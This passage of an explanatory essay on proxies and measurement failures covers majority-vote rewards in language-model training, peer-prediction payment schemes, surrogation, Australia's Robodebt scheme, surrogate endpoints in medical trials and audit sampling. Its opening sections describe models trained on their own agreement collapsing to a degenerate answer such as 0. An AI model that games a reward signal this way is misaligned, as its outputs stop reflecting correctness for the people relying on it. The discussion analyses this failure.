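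Rahman and colleagues give some independent support. They replaced some of the true answers in their training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models trained on maths or science kept their gains with up to 70 per cent of the answers wrong, but Llama models got worse at 50 per cent. With majority voting, only one of the models they tested kept improving, and it was specialised in maths.

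### Short runs and long runs

The evidence that votes can replace true answers is strongest for a single update. In Wilson and colleagues' full training runs, true answers still produced better results. After 20 steps, voting had raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on 500 maths problems from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while true answers had raised it to 84.5. The gap was much smaller for single attempts, where accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with true answers. The model had mostly learned to give on the first attempt an answer it would previously have reached by voting.

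These runs used only one model, from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. The runs were also short, at 20 steps of 256 questions each, or 5,120 questions in total. The DAPO run that collapsed had processed between 6,400 and 9,600 questions when it peaked, and the model that answered 0 had trained on about 32,000 by step 500. The models and settings differed, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before a collapse would have begun. Between steps 3 and 11, errors in their runs were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

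The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Early in training, a model's mistakes differ from question to question and have little combined effect. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every question. Once 0 starts winning votes on many questions, each win makes the model more likely to answer 0 on the others, and a larger batch doesn't help. According to Wilson and colleagues' theory, shared errors do lasting damage, but the theory doesn't predict when they will appear.

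Rewarding agreement also works less well on hard questions. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with true answers when a model trains on the test problems. On a 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.5 per cent to 22.1 per cent with voting and to 62.7 per cent with true answers. On an easier test, it improved from 59.1 per cent to 80.4 per cent with voting and to 90.8 per cent with true answers. The comparison favours true answers because the model could memorise them. But in the competition run, the model's attempts converged on the same answers faster with voting than with true answers. Accuracy with voting stopped improving at around step 125, once the attempts agreed almost completely.

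### Paying people to agree

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Reports that nobody can check, such as the LIBOR estimates banks gave on days without loans, have the same weakness. Economists have tried to design payments that reward honest reporting in such cases.

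Suppose a review site wants to know whether diners enjoyed their meals. Every meal is good in half of the cafés, and 60 per cent of meals are good in the other half, so 80 per cent of all meals are good. Two diners eat at the same café, and the site gives each of them one point if their reports match.

A diner who has had a bad meal knows that she is in the second kind of café, where the other diner still has a 60 per cent chance of a good meal. If the other diner is honest, her report has a 60 per cent chance of matching if she says "good" and a 40 per cent chance if she says "bad", so she does better by lying. Reports would match in 76 per cent of pairs if everyone were honest and in every pair if everyone always said "good", but in the latter case they would give no information about the food.

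### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better payment rule, called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It uses each diner's report to forecast what another diner will report, and pays the first diner according to how accurate the forecast is.

After a good meal, the chance that the other diner's meal is also good is 85 per cent, because the café is more likely to be one where every meal is good. After a bad meal, it is 60 per cent. The site therefore translates "good" into a forecast q of 0.85 and "bad" into 0.60, then pays

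1 − (x − q)²

where x is 1 if the other diner says "good" and 0 if he says "bad". This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster earns the most on average by giving the probability she believes.

| Her report | Other diner says "good" | Other diner says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| "Bad" | 0.84 | 0.64 |

If the other diner is honest, someone who has had a bad meal can expect 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 points for saying "bad" and 0.70 for saying "good". After a good meal, she can expect 0.87 for saying "good" and 0.81 for saying "bad". Honesty is now an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest.

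To set these payments, the site must know how often each kind of café serves good meals, and the diners must know this too. A diner's own meal must also change what she expects others to report. If every café were the same, either report would produce the same forecast, so she would earn the same whatever she said. The method also assumes that diners want to maximise their average payment and have no other reason to lie, such as owning the café.

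Even when all this holds, honesty is not the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "good", each diner earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 for honesty, and anyone who switches to "bad" earns only 0.84. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, though each diner then earns only 0.64. Peer prediction removes the incentive to lie when others are honest, but a group can still settle on an uninformative answer and can earn more by doing so.

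Strangers can learn to coordinate on uninformative answers even when they can't make a plan together. This happened in *Trick or Treat* (Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao and colleagues, 2014), an online experiment with a repeated peer prediction game. Most players in a comparison group without peer prediction payments told the truth. Repeated play makes coordination easier than in a one-off survey, but many rating systems also use the same people many times.

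### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec (2004) removed the need for the organiser to know the probabilities in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n predictions. People also earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

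Suppose 1,000 people eat at a café where 60 per cent of meals are good, and all honestly report whether their meal was good. Those who had a good meal predict that 85 per cent will say "good", and those who had a bad one predict 60 per cent.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 60% | 73.9% | −0.21 |
| "Bad" | 40% | 22.2% | +0.59 |

"Bad" scores higher although it is the minority answer. People who had good meals underestimated how common that answer would be, because their own experience gave them a better impression of the café.

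A diner who enjoyed her meal might later wish she had said "bad", but she does better on average by telling the truth, because she doesn't know which kind of café she is in. There is a 62.5 per cent chance that every meal there is good. If so, and she were the only one of 1,000 diners to say "bad", she would score about −5, because people would have predicted that 15 per cent of diners would say "bad" and only 0.1 per cent would have done so.

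Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. It also assumes that people with the same experience draw the same conclusions from it. If some diners think their own taste is unusual, or know more about the café than others, their predictions can differ in ways that the score doesn't allow for.

Uninformative equilibria remain here too. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and everybody scores zero. Prelec proved that no equilibrium has a higher expected information score than honesty, so a group can't raise its expected information score above the honest level by agreeing on an empty answer. The full payment also includes a prediction score, which can weaken this advantage. If the two scores have equal weight, the total across all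 respondents is always zero, and honest groups earn no more than groups that give empty answers. Everyone could also swap "good" and "bad" and earn exactly what they would for honesty.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in a survey of about 2,000 psychologists, with charity donations as the reward. Among those told that honest answers would earn larger donations, 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. Both figures are based on few admissions, and being told this may have affected the answers more than the formula did.

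Honest answers can still be wrong, so *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) adapts the idea to look for correct ones. Its method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if that answer loses the vote. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it. This works only if enough of the people who know the answer also realise that others will get it wrong.

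## Why institutions keep a number that has failed

The diners who all reported "good" kept giving an empty answer because it paid them. Organisations have other reasons to keep a number they know is inaccurate. Council tax, a local tax on homes, places each home in England in one of eight bands based on what it would have sold for in April 1991. Prices have since risen much faster in some areas than in others. In 2005 the government postponed a revaluation due in 2007, and England still uses the 1991 values. New values would make the tax fairer, but they would raise many households' bills and reopen arguments that the old values settled. Councils can still collect their money using the old bands, and buyers can still find out what they will owe.

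### What an inaccurate number is good for

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. From 1936, a flood-control project's expected benefits had to exceed its costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked the Corps's figures, and it responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating them. An engineer who knew the river might have judged better without the rules, but he could not have proved to a hostile senator that he was impartial.

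Porter concluded that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. British actuaries, whose position was more secure, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgement. Strict rules also give officials only limited protection. Ofqual applied a single formula to schools across England, but its grades were still overturned within four days because of public anger.

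Michael Power, a professor of accounting, gave another reason in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely examine an organisation's work directly, so they check its system for controlling the work, including targets, records and signatures. Suppose a hospital has to treat emergency patients within four hours. An auditor can confirm in a day or two that staff recorded arrival and departure times properly. A team of doctors would need weeks to judge whether the patients received good care, and might disagree. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep the four-hour figure, even if all its staff think it is a poor guide to care.

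Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. Staff may produce records for the auditors but carry on working as before, so the auditors learn little. Or staff may start to organise their work around the records. His book is an interpretation of British public life and doesn't measure how often either happens.

A shared number also lets strangers do business with one another. Two companies that had never met could tie a loan to LIBOR without negotiating a benchmark, and neither could easily drop it alone. All these benefits depend much less on the number's accuracy than on people using the same one from year to year, so an organisation can keep receiving them long after the number has stopped serving its purpose.

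### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The teacher in the multitask model knows that discussion matters but neglects it because the bonus rewards something else. If the school removed the bonus, she would go back to her old timetable. But people can also forget the difference between a measure and its goal, a mistake accounting researchers call surrogation. A manager whose job is to satisfy customers may come to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction.

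Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiments, people acting as managers learned a company's strategy and how the company measured it, then made decisions for it. The choice that most improved the measure could work against the strategy. The researchers varied whether participants' pay depended on the measures and, if so, on how many.

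Participants tended to make decisions as if the measure were the strategy, a tendency called surrogation, and more so when their pay depended on the measure. To test whether they simply wanted the money, the researchers removed the incentive in one version and, in another, changed it so that participants who favoured the measure gave up some pay. The tendency persisted in both. Paying people on several measures of the strategy instead of one reduced the additional surrogation that incentives caused.

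Choi, Hecht and Tayler explain this as a substitution that people make without noticing. The goal is harder to grasp than the measure, so people think about the measure instead unless something prompts them to reject the swap. In a 2013 follow-up, participants who helped select the strategy surrogated less, but those who only discussed it did not. A later study by Paul Black and colleagues found surrogation even when managers only saw a measure and their pay did not depend on it.

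Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found evidence for a second route. People paid on one measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe more strongly that it drove the result they were supposed to achieve. When they could explain their decisions in writing, they distorted them less and were less prone to surrogation, which is treating the measure as if it were the result.

These experiments are too brief to show how long the confusion lasts in a real job or how much damage it does. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that senior managers encouraged the confusion by designing dashboards so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy. The staff thought performance improved, but their opinion is weak evidence because someone who has confused the score with the goal will think a higher score is an improvement.

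### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a slower and more personal change in *Value Capture* (2024). A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words, then enters a setting that offers simpler versions, usually as numbers, and begins to reason with those instead. For example, she might buy a fitness tracker for her health and end up living by its step count. Nguyen draws on Porter's point that institutions prefer numbers people can understand without local knowledge. Such a number suits a large organisation but isn't tailored to her life, and by adopting it she lets others work out what matters to her.

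The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what. Any proxy distorts people's values by leaving something out, but they may still do better with it if their full values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad results. He uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which tuning, if it converges, drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest level.

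To adapt his numerical example, suppose a university department values the number of papers it publishes, x, and their significance, y, so that V = x + y. Time is limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. If the department maximises only the number of papers, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, wherever it started.

| Starting point | V at the start | V after maximising x | Change |
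|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

The same proxy helps a weak department and harms a good one. Neth calls his general condition for harm Actual Balance. It holds when the current situation has some of a quality the proxy omits, and losing all of that quality would make the situation worse than it is now, whatever else improved. He prefers this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which doesn't cover any goal with a limit to how bad things can get.

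Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the loss from doing without one. This department's best possible result is about 3.32 on each quantity, for a V of 6.64. If measuring significance as well would take more than 2.4 points off that, maximising the number of papers is the better policy. But a department that starts at 3 and 3 would do even better by changing nothing.

Neth improves on Nguyen's account by separating the cases where a simple metric does harm from those where it helps. But in his model V stays fixed while the proxy rises, whereas Nguyen worries that V itself will change. A department head who had come to care only about the number of papers would see no loss in the second row of the table. Neth's most practical advice, to stop optimising once things get worse, also relies on someone noticing the decline, and surrogation could prevent them from noticing.

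Neth adds that there may be "legal or institutional reasons" to keep using a failing proxy in public policy, but his framework doesn't cover them. Porter and Power describe reasons like these. The Australian government had several such reasons when it ran the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme from 2015 to 2019.

### How averaging created debts

Australia's welfare law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. Recipients declare their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which pays the benefits. Each employer separately reports those earnings to the Australian Taxation Office, often as one figure for the whole year.

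The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme used these two records. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post, reproduces most of the commission's overview. A computer system compared the employer's figure with the recipient's declarations and prompted her to explain any discrepancy. If she didn't reply, or her reply didn't explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had named. It then recalculated her benefit as if she had earned that average every fortnight, and sent her a demand to repay the difference.

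Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, when she has no income. Her employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Error | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 |

Every declaration she made was true. But if her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (a hypothetical rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and charges her with a debt of A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the debt to A$6,435.

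The errors cancel out exactly over the year, so checking the annual total would not reveal them. But the system calculated debts only for the fortnights when she was on benefit, and people generally claim benefit when they are earning little. The error in each of those fortnights was therefore to her disadvantage.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Human Services had used it before in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched what she had earned. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the commission, reported in Austaxpolicy that few recipients with any income had a stable income over the year: fewer than 3 per cent on youth payments, about 5 per cent on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 per cent on parenting payments. Among those whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed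 from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

### The savings forecast

Human Services had compared tax and welfare records for years and had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year its officers picked about 20,000 files with large mismatches and strong signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide pay details.

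The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. In its May 2015 budget, the government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this plan. The proposal to cabinet put the gross savings from the three years at A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review.

The forecast seems to have been based on the idea that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But a mismatch could arise without any overpayment, as in the example above. Officers had also reviewed the most suspicious files for those years, which probably contained most of the money, so what they had recovered from the top 20,000 files was a poor guide to the rest. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that departments document the data and assumptions behind such forecasts so that the finance department could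 test them.

The forecast influenced the scheme's design. The savings depended on handling most cases online with as few staff as possible, so Human Services deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters. Having officers ring employers, as they had before, would have prevented many false debts, but their salaries would have reduced the savings.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister when the commission reported, gave the final figures in a joint appearance published as *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, mentioned the 433,000 people the Federal Court had identified. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million but cost A$971 million, including the cost of winding it back, leaving the government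 A$565 million worse off.

The scheme raised debts worth slightly more than the A$1.7 billion that the original package was supposed to save. The two totals don't cover the same measures or years, but anyone who judged the scheme by the debts it raised could have thought it was going to plan.

### The burden of proof

Under the old process, Human Services had to find evidence that a debt existed, but Robodebt required recipients to prove that it didn't, sometimes for wages they had earned five or more years earlier. At the start of the scheme, the department's website told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want to ask a former boss for help or reveal that they had been on benefits.

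Failing to reply also counted against people. Human Services wrote to the addresses it had on file, but many former recipients had moved or stopped checking their online accounts. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

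Even answering the first letter, which asked people to confirm their employer's name and what they had earned, could create a debt. Many people confirmed the annual figure because it was right, but nobody had warned them that the system would then spread it over the whole period. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Some recipients sought a review, but according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission received evidence that the agency refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements.

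Some people did owe money, and the old process would have missed many of them. But nobody knows how many of the debts Robodebt recovered covered the cost of collecting them. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men affected by the scheme who had died by suicide.

### How officials handled the warnings

Human Services first suggested averaging income in late 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, pointed out that the law required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

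In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop it and work on the legal changes. By 3 March they had drafted a proposal for cabinet that said no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that how the department assessed income would stay the same. The expected savings from the reviews had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Partly for this reason, the commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer used averaging.

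The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one Human Services official engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while they prepared the cabinet submission. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct, though the royal commission had earlier found that he failed in his responsibility to ensure that cabinet was properly informed.

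Surrogation explains these events poorly, because an official who hides the averaging knows it is a problem. It may better explain the behavior of people less directly involved, who saw only a forecast and a count of mismatches.

Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, when it used to review 20,000 files a year. By Christmas, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister to explain how averaging produced the false debts. Ministers replied that the system hadn't changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money.

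After the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry, Social Services obtained new advice from one of its lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no legislation or court decision. The department gave it to the Ombudsman but at first held back the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, but letting people do so had always been part of the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other three people the royal commission had referred to it, and found too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

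In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law and that its debts were accurate given the information available. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report to journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. As Power might have expected, the scheme gained respectability because the Ombudsman had inspected its rules, when inspecting the debts would have discredited it. His method was only partly at fault, because he had also been deceived.

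Recipients who understood the process well enough could appeal to a tribunal. In several cases its members set aside a debt because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected the debts in those cases but kept the formula, as it did when payslips showed that a debt was wrong. It didn't appeal against the decisions, and it didn't refer any of them to Social Services until mid-2018. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier rulings, so other recipients couldn't learn of them.

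In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in draft advice that the law did not permit this use of averaging. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, guidance from Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, the scheme had operated under at least four names by the time it ended.

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish the debt. The department could have defended averaging and got a ruling on whether it was lawful. Instead, it recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not show a debt without further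 evidence of a steady fortnightly income.

The second case concerned Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and received a student benefit in the second half. The system had spread her wages across all twelve months. The government settled in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. That month the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. After recipients brought a class action, it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

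## Testing a proxy against outcomes and correcting it

Robodebt ended in court, but comparing a few hundred of its debts with real payslips would have exposed the fault years earlier. Medical researchers have thought harder than most about how to test a proxy this way. They use the term "surrogate endpoint" for something they can measure early, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of what patients care about, such as how long they live. A good surrogate can shorten a trial by years. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a type of early breast cancer in which about 13 years pass before a fifth of patients have died, but only about six before a fifth have either relapsed or died, so a trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could finish in about half the time.

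### Drugs that improved the heartbeat

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, early beats. Some drugs suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited 2,309 survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and looked for a drug that suppressed the beats in each of them. They found one for 1,727 patients. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to their drug or a placebo, so everyone in the drug group had already improved on the proxy, the number of extra beats.

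After an average of ten months, the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
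| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63** | **26** |

The drugs suppressed the minor irregular beats but increased deaths from the dangerous rhythms they were supposed to prevent. The researchers couldn't explain how. A doctor who saw only the early heart recordings would have thought the treatment was working.

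CAST's result also has a limited range, because the trial included only heart attack survivors with mild or no symptoms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice worked out when a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome in a comparison of treatments. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets two main conditions. First, the surrogate must help to predict the outcome. Second, once a patient's surrogate readings are known, her treatment must make no further difference to her risk:

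risk given the surrogate and the treatment = risk given the surrogate alone

The second condition is very demanding, because the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. If the condition holds, a treatment can't change the death rate without also changing the surrogate. Prentice adds that the changes in the surrogate mustn't cancel each other out and leave the average risk unchanged.

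Extra heartbeats met the first condition, since patients who had more of them died more often. They failed the second, because the drugs suppressed them but raised the death rate. The drugs must therefore have affected survival in some other way.

By this definition, a surrogate is valid only for particular comparisons. Prentice's example is that blood pressure might serve to compare two drugs for high blood pressure but is unlikely to serve for drugs that lower cholesterol. The same would apply to a video site that uses hours watched as a proxy for satisfaction. Hours might be a fair way to compare two video players, because a player that freezes less annoys people less. But they could be a poor way to compare two recommendation algorithms, because one might hold viewers' attention with videos they later regret watching.

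*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. For example, the second condition requires a difference of exactly zero, which no trial is large enough to prove.

### Why an earlier correlation isn't enough

The following made-up figures describe 1,000 heart attack survivors whose extra heartbeats do no harm. Patients with severe heart damage are more likely to have extra heartbeats and more likely to die.

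| Heart damage | Patients | Patients with extra beats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 20 |

Of the 500 patients with extra beats, 84 die (16.8 per cent), compared with 36 of the 500 without them (7.2 per cent). A drug that abolished the beats would save nobody, because the heart damage would still be there. Someone who knew only the two death rates might expect the drug to save 48 lives by lowering everyone's risk to 7.2 per cent. If the drug itself caused 30 deaths, the total would rise from 120 to 150.

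The correlation in this example is real, and a doctor could use it to decide which patients to watch closely. But it was observed when nobody was interfering with the beats, so it can't show what happens when somebody does. This is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart.

Buyse and colleagues describe another way a surrogate can fail to predict survival. Doctors see the surrogate readings during treatment and may treat patients with poor readings more aggressively. If the stronger treatment works, those patients catch up, and a drug that produced better early readings ends up with no survival advantage.

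Researchers can test a surrogate by comparing trials instead of patients. For each of several randomised trials, they measure how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the final outcome. They then calculate how well the first change predicts the second across the trials, using a figure called R², which runs from 0 for no predictive value to 1 for perfect prediction.

A proxy that predicts outcomes for individual patients may still fail to show whether a treatment improves those outcomes. Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no cancer left. These patients later had relapses and similar setbacks at less than half the rate of the others. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this early response barely predicted its effect on later setbacks (R² = 0.03).

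Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has numerical thresholds for such results, which *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports. A surrogate is highly reliable if even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72, and invalid if even the upper end is no more than 0.49. Applying these thresholds to the figures in Buyse and colleagues gives:

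| Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials | R² (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer found at breast surgery | Time without relapse or similar setback | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Invalid |
| Time without relapse, one type of early breast cancer | Survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Uncertain |
| Time until advanced bowel cancer worsens, earlier trials | Survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | Highly reliable |
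| The same, later trials | Survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Uncertain |

Buyse and colleagues consider the second surrogate good enough to use, so the German standard is strict. The bowel cancer figures are more worrying for anyone who wants to validate a proxy once and then rely on it. In the earlier trials, patients had few effective drugs left once their cancer had worsened. After better drugs became available, survival depended less on how long the first treatment had held the cancer back.

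Regulators often accept surrogates without this kind of evidence. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports a study of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases that the US Food and Drug Administration lists as possible grounds for approving a drug. For 22 of them, the researchers found no published analysis of pooled trials comparing the surrogate with any clinical outcome. That doesn't make all 22 bad, and some listed surrogates are well supported. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, quotes one expert who considers FEV1, the amount of air a patient can breathe out in one second, a strong proxy in chronic lung disease.

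### When health cost stood for health need

A proxy can also fail when people accurately record the wrong outcome. Ziad Obermeyer, who had helped to show that a stroke model was really predicting billing codes, later examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. He published the results with Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

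The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put patients in the top 3 per cent forward for a programme with more nursing support and easier appointments. The score was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so anyone who checked its forecasts against the bills would have found little wrong.

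Obermeyer and colleagues checked the algorithm's scores against patients' illnesses rather than their costs, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26 per cent. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that closing the gap would raise Black patients' share of those put forward for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

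They then trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label, the quantity each model learned to predict.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3 per cent |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the label with a combination of cost and health reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

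The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy. A condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so the count probably misses illness in people who seldom see a doctor, just as the stroke codes did. But the researchers also had blood tests and blood pressure readings, which supported the same conclusion. They found the fault without a perfect measure of health because the measure they used had different errors from cost.

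### Auditing a random sample

Most organisations can't record the true outcome in every case, but many could do so for a few hundred. If the cases are a random sample, simple arithmetic shows how far chance could have misled the auditor. For a share p measured in n cases, the usual 95 per cent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 400 cases and a share near one half, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. If an audit finds that 52 per cent of a company's automated refunds were correct, the true share is probably between 47 and 57 per cent. The margin hardly depends on whether the company issued 20,000 refunds or 20 million. To halve it, the auditor needs four times as many cases.

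Australia's Department of Human Services could easily have audited 400 averaged debts. Its officers would have needed about a week at the rate they once checked files by hand. If half the debts had been false, even a very rough estimate of that share would have been enough to stop the scheme.

Such a small audit is much less informative about minorities and rare harms. A random sample of 400 patients from Obermeyer's hospital would include about 49 Black patients, and the margin of error for them would be 14 points. If the auditor instead samples 200 patients from each group, the margin falls to 7 points for each. The auditor can then weight the results to estimate the overall figure. If a fault harms one person in 1,000, there is a 67 per cent chance that a sample of 400 contains no victims.

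The margin also covers only chance variation in which customers are sampled. Suppose the auditor writes to 400 customers and 280 reply, of whom 168, or 60 per cent, are satisfied. If the 120 who didn't reply were all dissatisfied, the true figure for the sample would be 42 per cent, and if they were all satisfied it would be 72 per cent. Following up with customers who haven't replied is often more useful than enlarging the sample.

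Some outcomes can be measured only if the organisation acts against its own rule. A lender that wants to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid has to lend to some of them. If it makes 400 loans of £1,000 and 30 per cent of the borrowers repay nothing, the test costs £120,000 in unpaid loans. A hospital can't run a similar test if that means withholding a treatment that patients plainly need.

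The record also has to come from someone the target doesn't reward. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set a four-hour limit on emergency waits. Official figures showed 90 per cent of patients were seen in time, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said so. Patients can misremember their waits, but they had no target to meet. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances, and some had put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds.

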